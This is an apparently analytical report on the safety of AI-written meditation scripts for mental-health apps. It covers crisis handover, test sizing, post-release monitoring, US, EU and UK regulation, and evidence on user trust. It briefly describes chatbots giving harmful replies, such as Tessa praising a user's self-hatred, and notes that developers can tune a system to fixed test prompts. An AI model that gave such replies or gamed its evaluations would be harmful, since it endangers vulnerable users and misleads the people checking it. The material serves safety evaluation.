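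Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* compared six models and found that only Claude and Grok 3 consistently invited the user to keep talking. Sentio doesn't assume this is better. More conversation could help the user feel supported until they reach someone, but a system that cannot keep anyone safe may act more responsibly by stopping and urging the user to contact a crisis service or someone they trust.

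The case for stopping the model is stronger for a script generator than for a general chatbot. The generator's model writes meditations, and more free conversation would give it more chances to promise that everything will be fine, or to become a confidant the person turns to instead of calling. But the contact can continue after the model stops. The fixed sequence for the American user asks a question, responds to the answer, suggests contacting a friend and stays open while the person waits. Clinicians can write further branches that offer another option after likely replies, such as "The line is busy" or "I've called before and it didn't help".

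The approved wording can also be better than the usual crisis paragraph. GPT-5 nano often gave helplines by region and simple grounding steps, sometimes after opening with "I'm really glad you reached out", and its replies consistently scored well. A model doesn't need to write such replies afresh each time. With several approved versions, the app could avoid sending the same text to someone it flags twice in one week. VERA-MH marks chatbots down for repetition.

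A fixed sequence will still sometimes give a person the wrong response, as Tessa did when it praised a user who had just described self-hatred. None of these tests measured whether people called the number, reached anyone or were safer afterwards. Clinicians can learn part of this from the log. If most people with a confirmed risk close the app at the first screen, the clinicians should rewrite that screen.

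## Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

A crisis log has no entries until people in danger have used the app, so the developer also has to look for failures before release. In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asked for comments on how to do this. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not binding, but it outlines a sensible test. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the developer would test the finished product, not just the underlying model, and would settle the scoring rules, experts and pass marks in advance.

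### The test cases

The finished product includes the templates, the output checks and the crisis handover. The test set needs ordinary, distressed and ambiguous messages, as well as long, complicated ones like those associated with more faults in the UTCO study. The FDA discussion paper adds paraphrases, repeated runs and long conversations, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review.

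Early signs of distress deserve as many test cases as open crises. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, built 2,160 scenarios from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had contributed to serious harm, such as suicide or psychosis. The simulated user's messages showed worsening distress, in stages taken from clinical models of each condition. Four models replied to these messages, and GPT-5-mini judged whether each reply improved the situation, worsened it or made no difference. GPT-5's replies improved the situation 76.4% of the time at the first stage and 93.0% at the fourth. For Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, the figures were 44.3% and 67.8%.

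The judge may have exaggerated this difference because it saw each reply without the earlier conversation but with a summary of how the scenario was expected to end. A friendly answer to a child who calls the chatbot her "secret best friend" looks worse to a reader who expects the child to become dependent on it.

A test for boundary drift can run one simulated user through 30 consecutive evening sessions, with notes that refer back to earlier evenings, while the app keeps its normal memory. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin (2026) argues that evaluators should assess the entire dialogue and record when the first warning sign appears and how it develops. Morrin cites a 40-turn OpenAI evaluation on suicide and self-harm in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation grew longer. The October version was more stable.

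Developers can also train or adjust a system to do well on a fixed set of prompts, so that good scores on that set mean little. One solution is to add a second set that has new cases for each release and is never shown to the people who write the prompts and templates.

Two clinicians should score the generated text separately, using a written list of faults, while software checks simpler things, such as whether the crisis screen appeared. The discussion paper favours experts who are independent of both the developer and the model's maker, and Innolitics notes that an LLM judge would need the same independence. Existing evaluation methods rarely have it. Golden and Aboujaoude compared seven frameworks for evaluating mental-health AI and found that nobody outside the original teams had validated any of them. Two teams had demonstrated theirs on their own chatbots.

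### How many cases are enough

A test without failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent cases all pass is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. With no failures, 300 cases support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support the claim that it is below 0.1%. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

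Testing can miss a rare but grave failure, such as the app playing a meditation when someone plainly states an intention to die. In the earlier example of an app with 100,000 weekly users, about 150 people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, or about 7,800 cases a year. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the app could still fail in 0.1% of those cases, or about eight a year. To support a claim of fewer than one failure a year, the developer would need about 23,400 tests without a failure.

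All of the test messages have to be crisis messages. If the developer took 3,000 messages from ordinary use and 0.15% of them showed suicidal intent, the test would include only four or five crisis messages. An app that misses half of all crises could still catch all of those by chance.

Repeated runs of the same message do not count as independent cases either. If the developer runs each message *m* times and the results for one message have a correlation of ρ, then *n* runs are worth about

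$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. With 100 messages, 30 runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 runs are worth about 194 cases, and the upper bound is 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Repeats are still useful for finding intermittent faults. A message that triggers a fault one time in ten will pass a single run 90% of the time, but 30 runs will expose the fault 96% of the time. A reasonable plan is to run most messages once or twice and the most dangerous ones 30 times.

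Scorers also miss faults. If they notice only 80% of them, 3,000 apparently clean cases support a bound of 0.125%.

### A separate limit for each failure

Each kind of failure needs its own limit, because in an overall score hundreds of pleasant scripts could outweigh one missed crisis. The table gives one possible set of limits for an app in which the model writes two sentences of each script.

| Failure | Test | Limit | What a pass supports |
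|---|---|---|---|
| The app plays a script after an explicit statement of suicidal intent | 3,000 different messages | None | Below 0.1% |
| The app misses an indirect sign of suicidal intent | 500 different messages | 20 | Below 6% |
| The script contains a false health claim | 600 scripts | None | Below 0.5% |
| A required part is missing or out of order | 600 scripts | 2 | About 1% or less |
| The app promises a cure or companionship | 300 courses of 30 sessions | None | Below 1% of courses |
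| The app interrupts someone who is sad but not in danger | 1,000 different messages | 20 | Below 3% |

No known classifier catches every indirect sign, so the limit for them is loose. This is one reason to keep the Help button on screen in every session. For boundary drift, a whole course counts as one case because its 30 sessions depend on one another. Each session has at most 35 generated words, so clinicians can read all the generated text from 300 courses in about 22 hours.

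The developer should write these limits down before the first run, because a team that finds four missed crises a week before launch will be tempted to decide that four is acceptable. If the app fails, the team should correct the cause and retest the app on new cases, since passing the old ones may only show that someone has fixed those particular messages.

### What simulated users cannot show

In the experiment by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, the user's messages were all written in advance, so the replies could neither calm the user nor make things worse. Simulated users who react to replies solve that problem, but they cannot lose sleep or withdraw from friends. Morrin points out that a person can deteriorate through compulsive use, lost sleep or isolation even if none of the sentences they receive are unsafe.

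It is also hard to judge a person's state of mind from a transcript. Two people can write nearly the same words when one is calm and the other is highly agitated, and Morrin notes that some of the patients at highest risk say the least. The proposed remedy is to ask real participants, after a short conversation, how certain they feel of a belief, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue, then track their sleep and behaviour.

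Clinical trials with people at risk are slow and expensive, and the FDA's discussion paper suggests several intermediate steps. In a shadow deployment, the system processes real requests but nobody receives its output. Trained actors can also play patients. After these steps, a developer could give the app to a small group of consenting users while clinicians read every script.

### Monitoring after release

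Like the studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed, evaluation frameworks neglect monitoring. Of the seven that Golden and Aboujaoude compared, two recommend some evaluation after release, but none specifies a system for tracking adverse events. Golden and Aboujaoude propose a system modelled on drug-safety monitoring. National centres would pool reports, everyone would use the same definitions, and set thresholds would trigger a new review or a withdrawal.

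An adverse event can be any harm to a user's health or safety during or after use, whether or not the app caused it. Drug safety uses the same convention, because people who must first prove a cause will leave out most of the doubtful cases. A developer could sort reports like this:

| Report | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Serious adverse event | A user harms themselves, needs emergency care or stops a prescribed medicine | A clinician investigates the same day and suspends the template or model involved |
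| Other adverse event | A user panics during a session or loses sleep to repeated late-night sessions | A clinician reviews it within a week; a second similar report suspends the template |
| Fault with no known harm | A script contains a false claim, or a crisis number is out of service | The team corrects the number at once, or withdraws the script and searches for copies |

User reports are valuable but incomplete. One user's screenshots were enough for NEDA to take Tessa down within a day. But a low number of complaints is weak evidence of safety, because people can't report an omission they haven't noticed, and someone in a crisis may never open the app again.

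Clinicians should also read a random sample of scripts. If they read 200 a week, they have an 87% chance each week of seeing a fault that affects 1% of scripts, but only an 18% chance of seeing one that affects 0.1%. A second sample can focus on risky sessions, such as those with long notes, newly supported languages or a user who has just answered "No" on the crisis screen.

Some apps monitor users with a depression questionnaire. Its questions should be fixed text, because researchers validated these questionnaires with set wording and order. Golden and Aboujaoude warn that scores may not be comparable if a model paraphrases the questions or works them into a conversation.

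One named clinician should be on duty with the power to withdraw any template immediately, without asking the product team. When a template is withdrawn, the app plays another approved one. Restoring the withdrawn template should take longer than withdrawing it and require the same two approvals as a new template.

### When to test again, and who should do it

Golden and Aboujaoude want every test result to be labelled with the model version and date it applies to, and to expire when the model changes. Other reasons to retest include a safety incident, an accumulation of smaller reports and a change in the law. The FDA's discussion paper also lists changes to prompts, retrieval and safety filters. Because a provider can change a model without notice, Innolitics recommends rerunning a test every night. For a script generator, the crisis messages are a good choice for the nightly test because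 software can check the result. Format needs retesting at the same time.

Experts disagree about who should run these tests. In November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss generative devices for mental health, as recorded in the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the Therabot project, said developers must test continuously themselves and the FDA should audit how they do it. Miguel Amador of Complear Health wanted independent organisations to take part. Leo Celi and a colleague from MIT asked the FDA to require a technical interface through which outside researchers, clinicians and patients could test a product. Testing works best when both developers and outsiders do it, because developers can test more often and outsiders have less reason to overlook a failure.

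The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release if the developer monitors more closely afterwards. Innolitics, which sells this kind of work, supports the idea, arguing that a study before launch covers only one version of a product while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group, told the committee that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates the problems later. It is reasonable to learn about a stray heading in a meditation from users after release, but not about a missed suicide plan, because monitoring would detect that failure only after it had affected someone at risk.

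### Linking transcripts to health records

Even good monitoring inside the app can't show whether a user went to hospital the following week. Morrin proposes that clinicians file short reports of episodes they suspect a chatbot contributed to, and that consenting patients donate their transcripts. Researchers would link the transcripts to health records, including records of admissions, self-harm, medication changes and the use of mental-health legislation. To protect privacy, they would collect as little data as possible, store names separately from conversations and work in secure research environments.

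Morrin hopes this would replace anecdotes with rates. Calculating a rate also requires transcripts from people who stayed well, which clinicians' reports alone would not supply. Donors may differ from other users, and people whose health is already worsening may turn to chatbots more often. Linked records could therefore reveal a pattern without showing that the chatbot caused it. Morrin suggests that supervised experiments comparing different chatbot settings could provide better evidence of cause.

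### When the FDA's device rules apply

In the United States, the rules depend first on what the developer claims the product does. In its January 2026 guidance, *General Wellness*, the FDA says it does not intend to check low-risk products meant only for general wellness against its device rules. Wellness includes relaxation, stress management and sleep. A product claimed to help treat an anxiety disorder falls outside this policy. Some mentions of illness are acceptable, as in the FDA's example of software that coaches breathing and relaxation skills to help people live well with migraine.

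The FDA also does not regulate some low-risk apps for patients. One of its examples, described in a legal article on Mondaq, is an app that gives people with anxiety a "Skill of the Day" exercise when they feel anxious. An evening breathing app could therefore reach users before any official has seen its tests. The agency states that coverage by the wellness policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

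The FDA's general wellness policy fits a fixed breathing exercise better than a model that writes freely. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* notes that the guidance does not specifically address AI-enabled products and that questions remain about generative ones. If a script marketed for relaxation tells a listener to skip sertraline, it directs a medical decision. Under the FDA's discussion paper, risk would depend on how strongly the output directs action and how serious the harm would be if the output were wrong. Hall Render reports that adding "talk to your doctor" might not make such an instruction less directive.

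Speakers at the November 2025 meeting disagreed about the wellness category. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the chatbot Ash, argued that existing rules deal with the main risks of low-risk wellness products. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research replied that the categories overlap and that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Her objection is strong for open conversation but applies less to a short template with a working handover, though the person using it can still become suicidal.

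A product marketed as a treatment for a mental disorder is a medical device and may need FDA review. FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression. It recommended trials with a better comparison than a waiting list, a count of missed safety events, and clear routes for reporting adverse events. Its members thought selling such a device without a prescription would be much riskier. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) also says that the product should make clear to users that it is not a human therapist, and that developers could include a single-tap button for emergency help. These recommendations are advice to FDA and are not legally binding.

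At the time of the meeting, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, none of which used generative AI for mental health. Golden and Aboujaoude report that there were still none in October 2026. In December 2025 the agency did clear an insulin-management tool, its first device in which patients talk to a language model. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, the same division of labour as in a template.

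Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the FDA had received hundreds of comments on the discussion paper by early November. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) states that formal policy could still be months or years away.

### State, EU and UK rules

American states have moved faster than the federal government. Golden and Aboujaoude summarise their laws and the main rules in Europe:

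| Place | Main rule | What it means for a script app |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island, Maine | AI systems may not deliver therapy | The developer should not offer or describe the scripts as therapy |
| Utah | Mental-health chatbots must make disclosures and protect privacy | The notice that the user is dealing with AI should be fixed text |
| California, New York | Operators must detect crises and refer users to help | The developer needs a tested handover and a record that it works |
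| European Union | The AI Act treats AI systems that qualify as medical devices as high-risk | A treatment claim brings much heavier duties than a relaxation claim |
| United Kingdom | The medicines regulator, the MHRA, is adapting its rules for medical software to AI | The developer has to check whether the app counts as a medical device |

These laws differ in what they cover, so an app that only plays meditations may fall outside some of them. Many of the state laws also do not cover general chatbots that people use for mental-health support but that are not marketed for it. A small breathing app that advertises help with stress can therefore face stricter rules than a general chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

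The same app can be a wellness product in one country and a medical device in another. A developer who sells it in several countries should decide what it will claim to do before writing the templates, because a single template sentence that promises to treat anxiety could change which rules apply.

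## Whether users trust dependable guidance and keep using it

Fixed text, a stable format and regular tests make guidance safer, but only for people who keep using it. *MindfulAgents* cites a study of 26 popular meditation apps in which about 95% of active users stopped using them within the first month. The four experts on the MindfulAgents project argued that people will trust guidance and build a routine around it if it has no hallucinations and keeps the same format.

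The paper supports this claim with the experts' own experience and the earlier Llama 2 experiment with 14 people. Research of that kind has mostly looked at single sessions, which can't show whether anyone forms a routine.

The claim also treats trust and use as the same thing. Trust is a belief that the guidance is reliable, while use is what people do, such as how many sessions they play. Someone may play a meditation every night because it is free and available at midnight, without much faith in it. Trust is warranted only if the guidance is as reliable as the person believes, so complete faith in a breathing script that lacks its dizziness instruction is unwarranted.

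### One session of each version

The MindfulAgents study first compared three versions of the app in a lab. The fixed-script version played a stored template for the goal the user chose, such as sleep or stress relief. In the second version, a model rewrote the template to suit the user's mood, chosen technique and past practice. The full version added a short chat before the session and used that chat to help write the script.

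Thirteen people (average age 27.5) used each version for about ten minutes, in varying order. The team added an artificial delay to the fixed-script version so that participants would not recognize it by its speed.

Eleven of the 13 people (84.6%) ranked the fixed scripts last overall, and 12 ranked them last for future use. Seven liked the full version best, and five preferred the one without the chat. The full version scored significantly higher than the fixed scripts for engagement, self-awareness and stress relief. Its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the other personalised version.

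These results concern the guidance's relevance. They don't test its dependability, because each person heard only one session per version and couldn't notice whether the format stayed the same from day to day. The fixed version also asked about the user's mood but didn't use the answer, which may explain why participants called it "generic".

### Two weeks of free practice

In the longer field trial, everyone first took a two-week meditation course and had to finish at least 11 of its 14 lessons. For the next two weeks, 29 people had the full version and 33 had the fixed scripts, and all could practise as much or as little as they liked. Both groups got daily reminders, and their pay did not depend on how often they practised.

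| Outcome | Personalised scripts | Fixed scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Total sessions | 425 | 279 |
| Sessions per person per day, as published | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Sessions per person per day, calculated from the totals over 14 days | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| Usability score (0 to 100) | 75.46 | 75.45 |

The published difference in daily use is statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the published averages do not match the totals. The personalised group practised about 1.7 times as often as the other group according to the totals, but 2.4 times as often according to the averages. A longer practice period would not explain the mismatch, because the period would have to be about 16 days for one group and 21 for the other.

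The published standard deviations, 0.07 and 0.04, also look wrong. If they described differences between people, nearly everyone with personalised scripts would have practised more than nearly everyone with fixed ones. But the published test statistic implies that, if each person with personalised scripts were paired with each person with fixed ones, the person with personalised scripts would have practised more in only about 73% of pairs. Personalised scripts probably did increase use, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

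The trial does not test the experts' claim, because the team did not vary reliability, measure trust or count errors in the scripts people heard. People used the fixed scripts less than the full version, even though the fixed scripts were presumably more consistent, so consistency alone was not enough to match the full version's appeal. The full version also had the chat, remembered past sessions and responded to more of the user's choices, and any of these could explain why people used it more.

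In interviews, some participants blamed repetition. One called the fixed version "boring and annoying" because choosing the same focus brought back the same text. Another, who had the personalised version, looked forward to finding out what was different each time.

The usage records only partly support this explanation. Use of the fixed scripts did not decline significantly over the two weeks, and the gap between the groups did not change significantly either. If boredom were the main cause, use of the fixed scripts should have started high and fallen as people heard the same text again. Perhaps the personal content attracted people from the start. A slow decline would also be hard to detect in 33 people over two weeks.

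Personalisation could be repetitive too. Three participants noticed that the AI kept bringing up the same event from their lives, which felt forced. Another participant said that beginners need a teacher with structure, while experienced meditators need the app to "get out of their way". About 84% of the participants had meditated before, and all of them had just completed most of a course. Beginners may benefit more from repeated instructions.

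More practice brought only modest benefits. Scores on a mindfulness questionnaire improved more with personalised scripts (p = 0.023), but changes in mood, anxiety and sleep did not differ significantly between the groups. Even the mindfulness result is weak, because correcting for the four outcomes would raise its p-value to about 0.09. The published test statistic also doesn't fit groups of 29 and 33, for which the p-value would be about 0.45. It fits a total of about 50 people, so some participants may not have completed both surveys.

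Satisfaction did not differ significantly either, so people can use one version more without clearly liking it more. Users in the Woebot trial were also about equally satisfied with the scripted and generative versions.

### Fixed steps in varied wording

*MindfulAgents* proposes varying the wording of scripts but not their clinical steps, to make them less boring while keeping them as safe as fixed scripts. Experts would break each script into small parts and decide how much each part may vary. A body scan, in which the listener moves attention through the body, might become a series of short passages, each with several wordings that follow the same clinical principle.

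If an exercise has six passages and experts approve five wordings of each, the app can assemble 5^6, or 15,625, different sessions from 30 wordings. At 40 words each, the experts have only 1,200 words to read, plus 125 pairs of neighbouring passages to check for awkward joins. But a nightly listener would hear each wording about every fifth night, so the sessions would feel less varied than their number suggests.

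The team has not tested this design. Technique names would also have to stay the same in every wording to avoid new format drift.

A fair test would give every group the same chat and choices and vary only the script. One group could hear identical text each time, another approved variations, and a third full rewrites. A fourth group could test the experts' original claim by hearing sound guidance whose order and terms change from session to session. The trial should run for several months and measure trust as well as use.

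### Using advice without fully trusting it

People may not use dependable guidance more, even if it builds their trust. In KFF's poll, 62% of people who had used AI for mental-health advice trusted it at least a fair amount to give reliable mental-health information, compared with 16% of those who hadn't. Trust may lead people to try AI, or good experiences may lead them to trust it. But the other 38% of users had turned to AI without that much trust.

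Convenience explains much of this. Among people who had used AI for any kind of health advice, 65% told KFF that wanting quick help was a major reason. Only 18% said a major reason was that the information was as reliable as a health care provider's. Franze, Lushington and Loetscher (2026), in *Conversational AI or a human professional for mental health advice?*, found a similar pattern among 82 Australians who had discussed their mental health with both AI and a professional. Participants strongly preferred AI for ease of access but rated professionals higher for trustworthiness and satisfaction.

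Satisfaction also doesn't predict use well. In KFF's poll, 85% of users were at least somewhat satisfied with the mental-health answers they got, but only 27% were very satisfied. In a survey of 19,000 adults in 18 countries by the insurer AXA and the polling firm Ipsos, more than six in ten had sought mental-health advice from AI, while 45% were dissatisfied with the advice (Euronews, 2026). Both figures are far above KFF's, so the surveys probably asked different questions as well as covering different countries.

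The American public is more sceptical than the users are. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a June survey of 3,488 adults. Of these, 36% thought chatbots did more to hurt people with depression and 17% thought they did more to help. Opinion was more even on stress, which is closer to what a meditation app deals with, with 29% choosing hurt and 22% choosing help. About three in ten were unsure. Adults under 30 are more likely than older people to use chatbots for emotional support, yet 41% of them thought chatbots did more harm than good for people with depression. The question was about people in general, and some respondents may think they are better than others at using a chatbot safely.

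Trust and use are still connected. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a survey in four European countries in which people who trusted AI health information more were much more likely to intend to use it. But intentions are weaker evidence of use than session records.

### How trust grows with regular use

Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, followed 24 people who used general chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. The participants kept diaries for two weeks and then gave interviews. Nearly half said they had come to trust a chatbot by checking its content, for example against what a doctor had told them. Seventeen had learned to shape its replies with instructions and feedback, and 21 said they felt in control of the conversation.

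One participant trusted the AI more because it followed specific instructions on how to respond. This sense of control is quite different from the consistency the meditation experts had in mind. A meditation app could offer some of that control by letting users choose the length, voice and imagined place, without letting them remove safety instructions.

Eleven participants later used the chatbots out of habit or felt emotionally close to them. One said that after six months, starting a conversation had become almost automatic. People can therefore keep using a chatbot out of routine after they stop doing the checks that first justified using it. Volpato and colleagues recruited only frequent users, so they could not learn much about people who lost trust and stopped using the chatbots.

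*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* tested whether regular contact raises trust. In the experiment, 52 people chatted with a friendly AI for five consecutive days and also spent a period journaling. Their trust in chatbots was almost the same after the chats (3.30) as after the journaling (3.25), although they saw the technology as much more empathetic after the chats. The experiment suggests that daily contact alone won't produce trust, but it doesn't settle the experts' claim, because "consistent" here meant daily contact, not a stable format or accurate content.

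Safety messages can also make users less willing to return. Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024), in *It happened to be the perfect thing*, interviewed 19 people who used generative chatbots for their mental health. Most used them several times a week, although many were sceptical of the advice. Many also found that scripted warnings and referrals disrupted the support they valued, and some felt rejected. One man began to avoid subjects that had triggered a warning. That reaction would be dangerous in a meditation app, because a crisis classifier can't detect a risk that the user hides.

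### What an AI label does to trust

People judge the same words differently depending on who they think wrote them. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 American adults advice on cholesterol, chest pain and egg freezing, and randomly told each person that it came from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" with medical training data, or ChatGPT. Across the cholesterol and chest-pain scenarios, average credibility was 3.53 out of 5 for the human nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. Describing the AI as a health specialist rather than as ChatGPT made no significant difference overall.

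The content mattered about as much as the label. Advice that matched common expectations scored 3.46, while accurate but surprising advice scored 3.12. The gap was wider for chest pain than for diet. This is a problem for sleep guidance, because many people believe that someone who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. A script that repeats this mistake may sound more credible than one that correctly tells the listener to get up for a while. Experts could add a short explanation to the fixed text wherever good advice is likely to sound wrong.

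In nine studies with 6,282 participants, summarised in *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*, people found identical AI-written replies more empathetic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. Licensed clinicians showed the same bias in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*. They could not tell AI-written psychological advice from an expert's, but they gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written.

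The paper *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* found that people may prefer a human even when they think the AI's replies are better. A high score in a blind comparison is therefore weak evidence that people will choose the app at home.

Developers should not hide the AI's role to gain trust, and some laws require disclosure. An honest label for a template would say who wrote each part, such as "Psychologists wrote the exercise. AI wrote the two sentences about your day." This might keep some of the credibility of human authorship, but mentioning AI could also reduce it. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an earlier experiment in which people found supposedly human replies less empathetic the more they suspected AI editing.

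### Trust after an error

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of respondents said that experiencing hallucinations had not changed their trust in AI, 20% reported a small decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some in the last group apparently hadn't known that models hallucinate until they saw an example in the survey. Many respondents adjusted their trust to the stakes and would not rely on a chatbot for an important question on a subject they knew nothing about.

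*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) sorted people's comments on different kinds of chatbot error. After a hallucination, 17.5% of comments expressed distrust, compared with 9.2% after an ordinary factual error. In another 20.1%, people made their trust conditional on future performance, and in 15.5% they expected to change how they used the chatbot. These are intentions, but the surveys of mental-health users suggest that people often keep using a tool they doubt.

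The source of a correction also affects trust. In an experiment in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted with a friendly bot called Drew, which either made a false statement about spinach or gave mistaken sleep advice to stay in bed. Later, a web page, an expert chatbot or Drew itself corrected the mistake. All three changed people's beliefs about equally well, but trust in Drew averaged 5.59 out of 7 when Drew made the correction, 4.76 after the web page and 4.79 after the expert chatbot.

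Sen and Lee's experiment can't establish their conclusion that self-correction avoids damage to credibility, because it had no group in which Drew made no mistake and didn't measure trust before the error. Participants in all three groups may have lost trust in Drew, and lost the least when it corrected itself. The published tests also appear to cover 102 people, not 120.

The result still suggests that a script app should make corrections during sessions rather than on the company's website. If clinicians find a false claim in Tuesday's session, Wednesday's session can open with an approved correction in the usual voice. If the mistake concerns medication, the app should contact the user at once, because they might not open it on Wednesday.

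Self-correction can also make users trust a system more than its accuracy justifies. One participant said Drew's correction made them more confident in its information, but the researchers had chosen the error in advance and arranged for Drew to correct it. A real model may repeat a false claim every night without anyone noticing, and one good correction is little evidence of how many other mistakes remain.

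### When trust is warranted

Safety depends most on whether people trust good guidance more than bad guidance. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to judge 15 chatbot answers about common health problems. Participants trusted the inaccurate answers less, by about two points on a seven-point scale. But depending on the question, between 11% and 36% still agreed that an inaccurate answer was accurate, with the highest share for a headache with disturbed vision. Whether the chatbot sounded confident or tentative made little difference, and disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion.

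Denecke and Gabarron judged the accuracy of the answers on their own, without a clinician's review. They did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, so their study can't cleanly separate their effects. It does suggest that adding "talk to your doctor" to a faulty script gives users little protection.

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants who did not know the source rated even low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. The models that wrote those answers are now old, but people may still be as likely to trust inaccurate answers. As models write more fluently, their remaining errors could become harder to notice.

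In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants used a chatbot to answer questions. Those who trusted it more did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. An app that increases trust without increasing accuracy would therefore leave its users more vulnerable to its errors.

Omissions make it even harder for users to judge reliability. Ni and colleagues found hallucinations in 6.5% of answers and omissions in 13.2%. A user who noticed 60% of the hallucinations and none of the omissions would think about 4% of the answers were faulty, when the true share could be as high as 20%. If a better model removed every hallucination but none of the omissions, this user would see no faults, but about one answer in eight would still lack something important.

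A stable format could make this worse, because users might trust a script with a familiar structure and a calm voice whether or not its content is complete. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) found that people considered AI health information simpler and better structured than professionals' information, and that its objective tone increased their trust.

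Fixed wording may partly counteract this. A user who hears "If you feel dizzy, stop counting and breathe normally" every evening might notice when the sentence is missing, while someone who hears a new script each time has nothing to compare it with. The app could list the safety instructions on screen before the session so that new users know what to expect.

Before release, a developer can test whether users' trust is warranted. Volunteers would hear either a complete script or the same script without one safety instruction, then rate how much they would rely on it. If both versions get the same rating, users' trust isn't evidence that a script is complete, and the developer has to rely on the expert checklist instead. Afterwards, the team should tell the volunteers which instruction was missing.
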